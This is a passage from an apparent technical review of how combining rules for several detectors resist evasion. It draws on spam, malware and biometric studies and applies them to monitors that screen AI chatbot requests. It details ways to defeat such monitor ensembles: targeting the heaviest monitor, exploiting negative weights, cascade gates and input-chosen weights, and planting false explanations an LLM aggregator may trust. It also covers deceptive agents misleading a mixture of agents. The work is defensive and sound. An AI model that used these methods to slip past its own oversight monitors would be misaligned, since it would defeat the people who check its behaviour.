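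In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) compared two ways of combining these tests. The first trained one linear classifier on all 549 tests. The second kept the text classifier as a separate member, split the other tests at random among two or ten smaller linear classifiers, and flagged an email if any member flagged it. They trained each classifier on 2,000 emails and used a test set of 55,419. The simulated attacker knew every weight and could switch off any test.

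With one test switched off, the single classifier missed about 70% of spam and the split systems missed 35% to 45%. The split systems also had up to twice the *hardness of evasion*, which is the average minimum number of tests an attacker has to switch off to get an email through.

The split systems resisted attack better, but with no attack the single classifier missed less spam and flagged less legitimate email. On a combined measure that counted a false alarm as heavily as a hundred missed spams, it did two to three times better. Some of the split systems' advantage under attack may come from flagging email more readily rather than from their structure, since they flagged more legitimate email even without an attack.

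In a second experiment from the same study, Biggio and colleagues introduced 619 SpamAssassin tests in six batches, leaving the old weights and the threshold unchanged. After each batch, a simulated spammer worked out the easiest way to get each email under the threshold, and gave up if the effort outweighed the email's value. More tests made evasion harder, and some spam was no longer worth disguising. Against the larger versions of the filter, a spammer who relied on changes designed for the previous version did worse than one who changed nothing. However, the simulated spammer needs the same effort to remove every point of score, whichever test it comes from. An attacker facing real monitors would first look for the points that are easiest to remove.

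### Weights that people tuned by hand

SpamAssassin's developers did not trust learned weights against spammers, so they adjusted a trained classifier's weights by hand. In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) measured the effect of this tuning by fitting new weights to 20,000 emails and comparing them with the hand-tuned ones on the next 20,000. They fitted the new weights with logistic regression and a *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier trained to leave as wide a gap as possible between the two classes.

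| Weights | Spam caught without an attack | Evenness of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 97.4% | 0.601 |
| Logistic regression | 98.4% | 0.200 |
| SVM | 98.3% | 0.147 |
| Average of 20 SVMs, each trained on 30% of the tests | 96.8% | 0.434 |

The detection figures are averages over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Evenness is 0 if a single test has all the weight and 1 if every test has the same weight.

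The filters with learned weights caught about one percentage point more ordinary spam than the hand-tuned filter. But when the attacker knew the weights, the hand-tuned filter held up much better than either learned one. This is probably because only the nine tests tied to the text classifier separate spam from legitimate email very well, so a learning algorithm gives them most of the weight.

The *random subspace method*, shown in the last row of the table, spreads the weight automatically. It trains many classifiers, each on a random selection of the tests, and averages their weights. A classifier trained without the strongest tests must rely on weaker ones, which raises the weaker tests' average weight. Ensembles built this way were about as robust as the hand-tuned filter when the attacker could change many tests. *Bagging*, which gives each classifier a random sample of the emails but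 all of the tests, made almost no difference because every classifier could still rely on the same nine tests.

The benefit of even weights depended on what the attacker knew. In a separate experiment on filters that weigh 20,000 individual words, Biggio and colleagues counted the changes needed to bring a logistic regression's average detection down to 80%. An attacker who knew the true ranking of the weights needed to change fewer than 20 words. One with a partly scrambled ranking needed more than 60, and one with a random ranking needed more than 400. On SpamAssassin, partly scrambling the ranking erased the hand-tuned filter's advantage, and the learned filters did better against random changes because an attacker who picks tests at random rarely hits the few with large weights.

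### Putting a limit on every weight

Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, reads an app's files without running it. It checks which permissions the app requests, which system functions it calls and which web addresses it contains. Each of these features is either present or absent. An SVM gives feature $k$ a weight $w_k$, computes the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and flags the app if the score is zero or more.

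Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, asked how far an attacker can lower this score by changing $K$ features. Let $|w_{(1)}|$ be the largest weight in absolute value, $|w_{(2)}|$ the next largest, and so on. Changing a feature moves the score by no more than its weight, so

$$f(x) - f(x') \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_{(k)}| \le K \max_j |w_j|,$$

where $x'$ is the altered app. An app with a score of $m$ therefore takes at least $m / \max_j |w_j|$ changes to hide. Halving the largest weight doubles this minimum, provided that the app's score stays the same.

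The defence follows from the inequality. The operator trains the SVM as usual but keeps each weight between a lower and an upper bound. Demontis and colleagues chose the bounds by testing several values and scoring each on detection at a 1% false positive rate, with a small bonus for detection under simulated attacks.

Tests of the method used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, with the 10,000 most informative features. Against an attacker who knew all the weights, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features. The bounded SVM's rate fell to the same level only after fifteen. Its largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM. An average of 50 SVMs trained on random parts of the data came in between, with a largest weight of about 1.

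The bounds barely hurt detection of ordinary malware. The average of 50 SVMs did best, catching over 96% of it at a false positive rate of 1%, and the ordinary and bounded SVMs were only slightly behind.

Fifteen changes are still few, and Demontis and colleagues describe the bounded SVM's performance against well-informed attackers as unsatisfying. They simulated attacks by editing each app's list of features, not the app itself, so their results don't account for the difficulty of keeping an altered app running. Forcing attackers to make more changes is useful because each change risks breaking the malware. But if an attacker can change enough features to make a malicious app look just like harmless ones, no choice of weights can separate them, and the only remedy is to use information that is harder to fake.

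Attacks that did not target Drebin had much less effect. When a commercial tool disguised the apps' code, every version of the detector still caught at least 90% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. A test that used only untargeted disguises would have missed almost all of the weakness that two well-chosen changes exposed.

The inequality also suggests caution about removing members that seem redundant. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, point out that a spam filter with a shorter word list may be just as accurate on ordinary email and yet need fewer changes to defeat. They propose choosing the set of features $\theta$ that maximises

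$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta),$$

where $G$ is ordinary accuracy, $S$ is the hardness of evasion and $\lambda$ sets how much security counts. An operator who wants to drop a monitor to save computation faces the same choice. If the operator looks only at $G$, a monitor that rarely changes a verdict on ordinary traffic will seem worthless, even if an attacker would have to fool it.

Later work on malware replaced simple features with whole neural networks, which are closer to monitors. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) combined several networks through a weighted sum of their logits, the same form as Anthropic's rule, and tested 26 attacks against six Android detectors, some of them trained on attacked examples. Combining networks improved robustness when the individual networks were already fairly robust, but had unpredictable effects when they were vulnerable. No detector withstood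 attacks that imitated harmless apps or mixed several methods. One of the mixed attacks also notably reduced detection by VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many antivirus products.

Consistent with the earlier work, Li and Li found that their hardened ensemble relied more on features that were only moderately informative, which made it more robust but less accurate on ordinary apps.

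### When evenness points the wrong way

These results make it tempting to judge a set of weights by how even it is. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2016), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, define the *weight evenness* of $d$ weights as

$$E = \frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{d\,\lVert w \rVert_\infty} = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{d \max_i |w_i|}.$$

It equals 1 when all weights have the same size and $1/d$ when only one is not zero. In the five-monitor example, the best monitor had a log-odds weight of 2.197 and the other four had 0.847 each, so

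$$E = \frac{2.197 + 4 \times 0.847}{5 \times 2.197} = \frac{5.586}{10.986} = 0.51.$$

Equal weights would give 1, and a single monitor deciding alone would give 0.2.

The SpamAssassin figures come from an older formula, $\frac{2}{d-1}\left[d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} F(k)\right]$, where $F(k)$ is the share of the total weight that the $k$ heaviest members hold. This formula gives 0.76 for the same five monitors, so figures from the two formulas are not comparable.

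Neither formula measures security itself, and Demontis and colleagues found a case in which $E$ ranked two classifiers in the wrong order. The task was to find malware in PDF files by counting 114 keywords, each of which stands for an action that something in the file performs. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing one can break the file. One classifier, trained to use few features while keeping its largest weight small, had less even weights than an ordinary SVM but held up better under attack.

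This is because $E$ counts every weight, including those the attacker cannot exploit. A hypothetical detector with four features illustrates this. A positive weight makes a file look more suspicious, and a negative weight makes it look less so.

| Weights | Evenness $E$ | Largest drop from adding one feature | Drop as a share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +1, −1, −1 | 0.44 | 1 | 14% |
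| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 1.00 | 2 | 25% |

An attacker who can only add features cannot exploit the +4 weight. The detector with less even weights is safer, because its largest weight is on a feature that the attacker cannot remove.

By the same reasoning, a monitor that is very hard to fool can safely have a large weight. In their Android study, Demontis and colleagues suggest this for features, but warn that it may be very difficult to tell which ones are hard to manipulate. An operator has good reason to spread the weight when it is unclear which monitors are fragile, but can do better by giving the robust ones more weight if they are known.

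More even weights do not always make a detector more robust. In the 2010 spam experiments, some random-subspace ensembles of SVMs that weighed individual words had slightly more even weights than a single SVM, but none was more robust against an attacker who knew the weights.

With only a handful of yes-or-no votes, $E$ is also a poor guide to whether the verdicts change. In the five-monitor example, every verdict stays the same while the best monitor has between two and four times the weight of each of the others, yet $E$ falls from 0.58 at a multiple of 2.1 to 0.41 at 3.9. Lowering the multiple from 2.1 to 1.9 turns the rule into a simple majority but raises $E$ only to 0.62. With so few monitors, an operator learns more by listing which combinations of votes are enough to flag an item.

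### One forged fingerprint

Biometric systems resemble a set of monitors more closely than spam filters do, because they combine a few complete detectors, called *matchers*. One matcher might compare a face with a stored record, and another a fingerprint. The attacker is an impostor who wants the system to accept a forged trait. Rejecting a genuine user is the equivalent of a false positive.

*Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010) gives two reasons to doubt the once-common argument that an intruder would have to forge every trait to fool a multimodal biometric system. A system with several matchers has more points to attack, and an intruder may get in by defeating only some of them.

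How far one forgery gets depends on the rule. A standard choice is to add the logarithms of the matchers' *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a score from a genuine user divided by the probability of seeing it from an impostor. Suppose a matcher's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for impostors and on $\mu$ for genuine users. The logarithm of the ratio for a score $s$ is then

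$$\ln \frac{p(s \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s \mid \text{impostor})} = \mu s - \frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

Each score is multiplied by $\mu$, so the matcher that separates the two groups best gets the largest weight. These weights serve the same purpose for scores as log-odds weights do for votes.

An invented system has $\mu = 3$ for the face and $\mu = 4$ for the fingerprint, with independent errors. The rule computes $3s_{\text{face}} + 4s_{\text{finger}}$ and accepts anyone who scores above a threshold that lets in 0.1% of ordinary impostors. The alternative in the last column accepts a person only if both matchers do. Its two thresholds are equal and together also let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors.

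| Person at the sensor | Accepted by the weighted sum | Accepted if both matchers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impostor | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Impostor with a perfect copy of the face | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Impostor with a perfect copy of the fingerprint | 54.4% | 3.1% |
| Genuine user | 97.2% | 85.9% |

One forged fingerprint raises the impostor's chance of getting in from 0.1% to over 50%. The weighted sum allows this because an excellent fingerprint score makes up for a poor face score. The second rule requires both matchers to agree, so a good fingerprint score can't make up for a poor face score, but it turns away 14% of genuine users instead of 3%. Requiring agreement corresponds to flagging an item if any monitor flags it, and the trade-off is the same as in the SpamAssassin experiment with split classifiers.

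An imperfect forgery can also succeed. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues (2011) note that earlier studies had assumed an exact copy of the trait, so they also modelled weaker fakes. They found that the likelihood-ratio rule could still be highly vulnerable when the attacker forged only one trait. In the invented system, a fake fingerprint that moves the average score only halfway towards a genuine user's lets in 6.8% of impostors, 68 times the normal rate.

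Combining matchers may still be better than relying on one. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated scores ranging from ordinary to completely forged and combined them by three rules. The combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers. The invented system shows how combining can either help or hurt. Its fingerprint matcher alone, with the threshold set to let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors, would accept 82% of the perfect copies, so adding the face matcher helps. But a forged fingerprint gets more than half of impostors past the combined system, and it would not help them against the face matcher alone.

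Changing the rule does not always solve the problem either. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues found that a system combining face and iris recognition was highly vulnerable to *indirect attacks* under every rule they tried. These attacks target the system's internal workings instead of showing a fake to the sensor.

In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju proposed two new rules that take account of how secure each matcher is, as well as the match score and the quality of the sample. One extends the likelihood-ratio rule, and the other uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. Both withstood the forgery of one trait better than traditional rules did. An aggregator for monitors could use the same kind of information, but its operator would first have to measure how hard each monitor is to fool.

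### From features to whole monitors

The bound on the attacker's gain holds for any weighted sum, whether its inputs are words, permissions or monitor scores. But several of the conditions that made evenly spread weights effective are different for monitors.

Drebin has far more features than the five monitors have members, so it had more room to spread its weight. In the ordinary Drebin classifier, the heaviest of the features that attackers changed most often had 0.25% of the total weight, which is 25 times an equal share of 0.01%. The best of the five monitors has 39% of the weight, only about twice an equal share, and no rule can reduce all five shares below 20%. Bounding Drebin's weights raised the number of changes an attacker needed from two to fifteen, while equalising the five monitors' weights raises the number an attacker must fool for certain success from two to three.

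The attacker also needs less knowledge when there are so few monitors. A spam test picked at random from 549 will probably be unimportant, but a monitor picked at random from five has a 20% chance of being the best.

Limiting a weight also gives less protection if the score it multiplies is unbounded. A Drebin feature is either 0 or 1, so changing it moves the sum by its weight. A monitor's logit has no fixed range. With a weight of 0.5, a logit that falls from 4 to −4 lowers the sum by 4, and one that falls from 4 to −10 lowers it by 7. The PDF keyword counts had the same problem because a file can repeat a keyword many times. Demontis and colleagues capped each count at the highest value in the training data. An operator who adds logits can similarly clip each one to a fixed range, though this discards some of the evidence from logits outside that range.

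The most important difference is how much control the attacker has over individual detectors. The spam and malware simulations changed one feature and left the others alone, and a biometric impostor can forge a fingerprint without touching the face. Someone who writes to a chatbot can change one monitor's score only by changing the input, which the other monitors also read. A rewrite aimed at one monitor may leave the other scores unchanged, lower them too, or raise them.

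This matters because bounded weights are the best protection only against attackers who change a few things. Demontis and colleagues distinguish *sparse* attacks, whose cost depends on how many features they change, from *dense* attacks, which change many features slightly. They draw on a result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor linking each kind of attack to a different penalty on the weights. For a weighted sum, the link is a short calculation. If an attacker can shift the members' scores by amounts $\delta_i$, the largest possible drop in the sum depends on what limits those shifts:

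| Limit on the attacker | Largest drop in the sum |
|---|---|
| The sizes of the shifts add up to at most 1 | $\max_i \lvert w_i \rvert$ |
| The squares of the shifts add up to at most 1 | $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ |
| Each shift is at most 1 | $\sum_i \lvert w_i \rvert$ |

The first limit describes an attacker for whom it is best to spend everything on one member. The third describes a rewrite that can lower every score at once. Scaling the five monitors' weights so that they add up to 1 gives these values:

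| Limit on the attacker | Drop with log-odds weights | Drop with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Squared shift | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Each shift separately | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Equal weights halve the damage from an attack on a single monitor. They reduce the damage by a tenth if the attacker can spread the effort across several monitors, and they do nothing against a rewrite that lowers every monitor's score by the same amount. An operator can tell which case is closest by recording every monitor's score before and after testers rewrite a request. If only one score falls, a limit on that monitor's weight will help. If all the scores fall together, the operator needs a monitor that responds to something the rewrite leaves unchanged.

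## How the combining rule itself can be exploited

Capping a monitor's weight limits its effect on the verdict only if its score is capped too. A learned rule can also give a monitor a weight with the wrong sign, let one monitor decide whether the others run, or change the weights according to the input. Some of these weaknesses let an attacker through even when most or all of the monitors are working normally.

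### One very confident "safe"

In this invented example, the aggregator weights three monitors equally and flags an item if their logits, which have no fixed range, sum to more than zero.

| Item | Guard | Probe | Judge | Sum | Sum with a floor of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all three right | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful, judge misled | 3 | 2 | −8 | −3 | 2 |
| Harmless, guard and probe wrong | 2.5 | 1.5 | −8 | −4 | 1 |

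In the second row, the judge's logit of −8 (a probability of about 0.03%) cancels two correct alarms. If the operator clips every logit at a minimum of −3, the judge can cancel at most 3 points of alarm, and the aggregator flags the item.

In the third row, the judge's confident score is correct, but the floor stops it from outweighing the other two. The aggregator receives almost the same three scores in both rows, so no rule that reads only the scores can reliably get both right. An operator who adds a floor will usually have to raise the threshold to restore the old false positive rate, and will then miss some harmful items that trigger only weak alarms.

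The right floor depends on how often attackers fool the member. Let $z$ be the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Suppose that on a share $\varepsilon$ of harmful items, an attack makes the member's score look exactly like a score for a harmless item. The evidence in the score is then

$$z' = \ln\left(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,e^{z}\right),$$

which never falls below $\ln \varepsilon$. The floor is −3.0 if $\varepsilon$ is 5% and −1.6 if it is 20%. High scores barely change, so this attacker gives the operator no reason to add a ceiling. An aggregator without a floor implicitly assumes that nobody ever fools the member.

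If the aggregator averages three monitors' probabilities instead of their logits, one monitor can lower the average by at most 1/3. But this treats 0.99 and 0.9999 as almost the same score, which loses the evidence in very confident alarms. Taking the median goes further and ignores extreme scores altogether.

The limit can differ between members. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) separates features that an attacker can change easily from those that are harder to change, and caps how far changes to the easy ones can lower the score. For example, an attacker can easily hide the name of a hash function from a detector of web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Hiding it may still change the result for a borderline page, but cannot clear a page that the classifier flags with high confidence. An operator could do the same by setting a high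 floor for monitors that testers fool easily and a low one for the rest.

### When more suspicion lowers the total

A regression fitted to correlated monitors can give one of them a negative weight. Suppose monitors A and B both respond to technical vocabulary, but A also detects harmful intent fairly well, while B barely does. If both scores are high, vocabulary may be the cause, but if only A's is high, harmful intent is more likely. The regression therefore subtracts B's score to correct for the effect of vocabulary on A's.

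To put numbers on this, let both scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and on $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for harmful ones. Let their correlation be $\rho$ within each group. With enough data, logistic regression finds the weights

$$w_A = \frac{\mu_A - \rho\mu_B}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad w_B = \frac{\mu_B - \rho\mu_A}{1-\rho^2}.$$

B's weight is negative whenever $\mu_B < \rho\mu_A$, that is, when B is much weaker than A and closely correlated with it. With $\mu_A = 3$, $\mu_B = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the weights are 3.75 for A and −1.25 for B. The negative weight improves performance on clean data, but it also lets an attacker lower the total by raising B's suspicion score.

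| Harmful items detected at a 1% false positive rate | No attack | B's score raised by 3, A's unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 79.8% | 36.3% |
| No negative weights allowed | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Under the restriction, the best weight for B is zero, so the second rule uses A alone. This lowers detection by 4.8 points but eliminates the weakness.

Because B's weight is negative and a third the size of A's, the attack works only if the added text raises B's score more than three times as much as A's. That may still be easier than fooling A, because adding alarming words takes less skill than hiding harmful ones. A negative weight can also arise by chance when the validation set is small, and then it does not improve accuracy.

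### What a monotone rule costs

Forbidding negative weights makes a weighted vote a monotone rule. For any aggregator $f$, the condition is

$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

Majority votes and medians also meet this condition. Li and Li required the weights of their malware ensemble to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Some tree-fitting software can enforce the same condition on a second stage made of decision trees.

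The idea has a longer record in malware detection, where attackers often add harmless-looking material to a malicious file. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that such additions cannot fool. The researchers identified which features of an existing detector an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. For example, an attacker can easily make a program import an extra library, but removing one the program uses may break it. They dropped features that an attacker could change freely in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. About half of the 200,000 features remained, and the researchers fitted boosted decision trees to them under a monotone constraint.

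Averaged over five test periods, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for an ordinary detector. Incer and colleagues treat the difference of about 13 points as the detection given up for security. But the ordinary detector also had all 200,000 features, so the difference reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the loss of half the evidence. Someone combining monitors would lose only the detection given up to the constraint, and that loss was very small in Ting and Witten's stacking experiments.

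Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either detector flagged it. The combination caught 73% at a false positive rate of 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and no permitted change could hide those files, but an attacker could still hide the other 17%.

Microsoft adopted the method for its Defender antivirus in late 2018, using logistic regressions that ignore all evidence of harmlessness. These caught less malware overall than the standard models, but one of them protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. The regressions also ignored digital signatures, because some attackers had obtained valid ones by posing as registered businesses. Microsoft runs the monotone models alongside the ordinary ones and combines them by stacking. A stack preserves a monotone model's guarantee only if the other models' scores cannot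 outweigh its own.

More recently, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The five attacks inserted code from harmless apps into malware. None got past any monotone detector, while the strongest got past most of the non-monotone detectors almost every time. The table shows the loss in F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

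| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

The last design learns to turn each feature of an app into a list of numbers. It then keeps the highest value in each position across all features and combines these maxima with non-negative weights. An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. Because the first step has no monotone constraint, the design loses less than the others.

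As a control, Herzog and colleagues made only the last layer of DeepDrebin non-negative. This reduced F1 from 37.5 to 17.5, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time because added features could lower the values that reached the last layer. Similarly, a monotone aggregator prevents an attacker from benefiting by raising a monitor's score, but it doesn't prevent text from lowering that score.

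Researchers disagree about whether full monotonicity is worth imposing. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) considers it too strong because it also constrains the scores of harmless files, and proposes a narrower rule under which adding content to a malicious PDF cannot get it classified as harmless. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. On that view, monotonicity is too restrictive only when the inputs are badly chosen. Monitor scores are well suited to it because each score already reflects the balance of evidence for and against harm.

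### Gates and cascades

The first member of a cascade, such as the probe in Anthropic's system, has more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose the classifier runs only when the probe's logit is above −2, and that on some harmful item the probe gives −3 and the classifier would give 10. If both ran, the total would be $0.55 \times (-3) + 0.45 \times 10 = 2.85$, which is above a threshold of zero. In the cascade, the item passes because the probe's logit is too low for the classifier to run.

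The cascade therefore cannot detect a larger share of harmful items than the first member passes on. An operator can raise this limit by lowering the first threshold, but the second member then runs more often.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a gate that passes on plenty of traffic need not do much harm. Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier cascade of two text classifiers, in which the first passed about 10% of traffic to the second. They set the first classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. Outside testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the rate for a single classifier that read everything. However, the cascade used newer classifiers, which may have hidden harm done by the gate, and testers took less time on average to find a weakness than they did with the single classifier. Experts outside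 the bounty programme, working hard and using automated tools, also found attacks that worked on every question.

Some cascades can stop early on either a "harmful" or a "harmless" verdict. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a monitor that starts with a linear probe and adds more complex terms only while the estimated probability of harm lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. If the linear probe gives a harmful input a low enough probability, the monitor stops before later terms can correct the error. Requiring more confidence for "harmless" than for "harmful" would make this rarer, but it would also give up much of the saving in computation, since nearly all traffic is harmless and the saving comes from dismissing it quickly.

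Random audits are a remedy that takes less compute. Suppose the operator sends the second member a random 2% of the items that the first member dismisses, and that the second member detects 90% of attacks designed to fool the first. Each attempt then has only a 1.8% chance of detection, which is poor protection against a single request, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has an 84% chance of being caught at least once. If the gate normally sends 5.5% of traffic to the second member, the audits raise that to 7.4%.

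A cascade can even be less robust than its best member. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied image classifiers that can sometimes prove that no small change to an image would alter their answer. The cascade tries the classifiers in order and uses the first one that can supply such a proof. Researchers had assumed that the proof then covered the whole cascade, but Mangal and colleagues gave a simple counterexample:

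1. For the original image, the first classifier has no proof. The second has one, and the cascade gives its answer, "cat".
2. For a slightly altered image, the first classifier does have a proof, for the answer "dog". The cascade now says "dog".

Both proofs are correct, but the small change altered the answer by changing which classifier gave it. Mangal and colleagues' attack found such changes for up to 88% of the images on which a cascade's answer was correct and labeled as proven. In the worst case, a cascade's claimed accuracy under attack was 97%, but its actual accuracy was only 11%. A weighted vote can combine the same classifiers without invalidating their proofs.

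Kramár and colleagues cite this result as a caution in their review of cascades for monitoring. Monitors do not provide such proofs, so the figures do not apply to them. But a monitor cascade also uses the input to choose which stage makes the decision, and an attacker can target that choice.

### Weights that change with the input

Some aggregators use a small network to choose the monitors' weights for each item. This makes sense if one monitor is better on code and another on conversation. But the attacker can then try to mislead the network instead of the monitors.

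Suppose the network gives the code monitor a weight of 0.9 on anything that looks like code, and gives the conversation monitor 0.9 on everything else. On a harmful conversation, the code monitor's logit is −2 and the conversation monitor's is 5. With the correct weights, the combined logit is $0.1 \times (-2) + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.3$. If the attacker adds enough code to swap the weights, it falls to $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 5 = -1.3$, and the conversation passes even though neither monitor's logit has changed.

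When the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, an attacker who fully controls them can lower the combined score to the lowest member's score. The system then flags an item only if every member would, so the attacker can evade it whenever the members disagree.

An operator can limit the damage by mixing the chosen weights with equal ones. With half of each, the swapped weights become 0.7 and 0.3, and the total is 0.1, just enough for a flag. However, the total under the correct weights falls from 4.3 to 2.9. The operator can also choose the weights from something the attacker does not write, such as which product the request came through. A third approach is to train the weight network on attacked examples, as in ARHOCD, a detector of harmful online content.

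### Decision trees and forests

Even when a decision tree is monotone, a small change in one score can flip its decision. The hypothetical tree in the first section caught the disguised request only because the request's probe score, 0.90, was above the cutoff of 0.85. If a small rewording lowers that score to 0.84, the tree lets the request through. The same change lowers the weighted vote's total only from 0.58 to 0.55, which is still above its threshold of 0.5.

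Combining hundreds of trees smooths out some of these steps, but in early tests it did not make the result robust. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) trained seven kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then looked for the smallest change to each of 100 images that would cause a mistake. They measured the size of a change by the number of pixels changed, the total change, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any pixel. Boosted trees and random forests were the least robust on all four measures, even though they misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of ordinary test images, against 1.5% for linear classifiers.

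Finding the smallest change is computationally hard in the worst case, but a standard optimisation program still found it for the ordinary trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees with a method they call *adversarial boosting*. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Before adding each tree, they made an altered copy of every training image, changing up to 28 of its 784 pixels to mislead the current model, and trained the new tree on both the originals and the copies. After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images. It was slightly more accurate than before, and an attacker had to alter more pixels to change its answer than for any other model tested. But it was less robust than the original trees on the other three measures.

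This would be a bad tradeoff for an aggregator with a few inputs, because a rewritten request can shift every monitor's score a little, and the hardened trees handled that kind of change worse.

Herzog and colleagues' Android tests show a similar pattern ten years later. Their best-informed attacker got every detected malicious app past a random forest, past boosted trees, and past a forest hardened against small numerical changes but not added features. Boosted trees with a monotone constraint resisted every attack. Retraining the ordinary random forest every month on attacked apps helped only a little, and the attacker still got 73% to 80% of detected apps through.

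Whether to use a tree-based second stage also depends on how much accuracy it adds. If learning interactions between members helps as little as it did in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, a smooth monotone rule is the safer choice.

### Language models as aggregators

An operator can also give the monitors' reports to an LLM and ask it for a verdict. Unlike the rules above, an LLM can read explanations as well as scores. Suppose two monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, and a third reports 0.1 with the comment that the customer runs approved security training and the other alarms are a known fault. A weighted vote would ignore the comment, but an LLM may believe it and dismiss both alarms. An attacker can plant such a comment without compromising a monitor, because a monitor that quotes the item in its explanation passes the attacker's words to the aggregator.

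*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured how far one deceptive member can mislead such a system. The study used a *mixture of agents*, in which several LLMs answer a question, a second layer of LLMs reads and improves the answers, and a final LLM, the aggregator, writes the result. The first two layers had three models each. The system had to answer 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator never saw the passages, so it had to rely on the second layer's arguments.

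In the worst case, each agent had only part of the passage. The aggregator was right 37.9% of the time alone and 92.8% of the time with six honest agents. Accuracy fell to 44.3% when one agent in the second layer was deceptive. Removing that agent and its part of the passage raised accuracy by 45 points, so the false argument did far more harm than the loss of that text.

Wolf and colleagues also compared two kinds of deceptive agent, this time giving every agent except the aggregator the whole passage. A *promoter* received a wrong answer and argued for it as if it were true. An *opposer* argued for the wrong answer, attacked the right one, and could invent evidence.

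| Size of the aggregator (parameters) | All honest | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

In a simple vote, the promoter and the opposer would do equal damage, since each supports one wrong answer. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of better-made false arguments. Larger aggregators were less affected by these arguments on this task, but on AlpacaEval, where models answer open-ended questions, one deceptive agent did about the same damage whatever the aggregator's size. With a 70-billion-parameter aggregator, the agent lowered the system's win rate against a reference model from 49.2% to 37.9%, slightly below the aggregator's win rate on its own.

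The researchers tried four defences in the worst case described above:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Label each argument by the group it resembles, and let the aggregator decide | 55% |
| Run the aggregator on different subsets of the arguments and take a majority vote | 61% |
| Run it on subsets, discard the smaller group of answers, and let it combine the rest | 80% |
| Sort the arguments into two groups and discard the smaller one | 82% |

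The first and last defences used the same grouping, but telling the aggregator which arguments were unusual gained 11 points, while removing them from its input gained 38. The simple vote did less well partly because, with three arguments, the deceptive one appears in at least half of the subsets. All the successful defences depend on honest arguments being in the majority and resembling each other, which would not be the case if one input misled two of three monitors.

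*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a study of LLMs acting as a jury, found that the jurors were too hard to persuade, and warns that a panel whose members cling to first impressions only appears to deliberate. This is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' result, because their aggregator had no evidence of its own, while the jurors had already formed a view. An operator who wants an LLM to weigh explanations could therefore have it judge the item before reading them, though neither study tested this. Counting the LLM's judgment as one more score in a fixed, monotone rule would also limit the harm if a false explanation changed it.

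## When one input misleads several monitors at once

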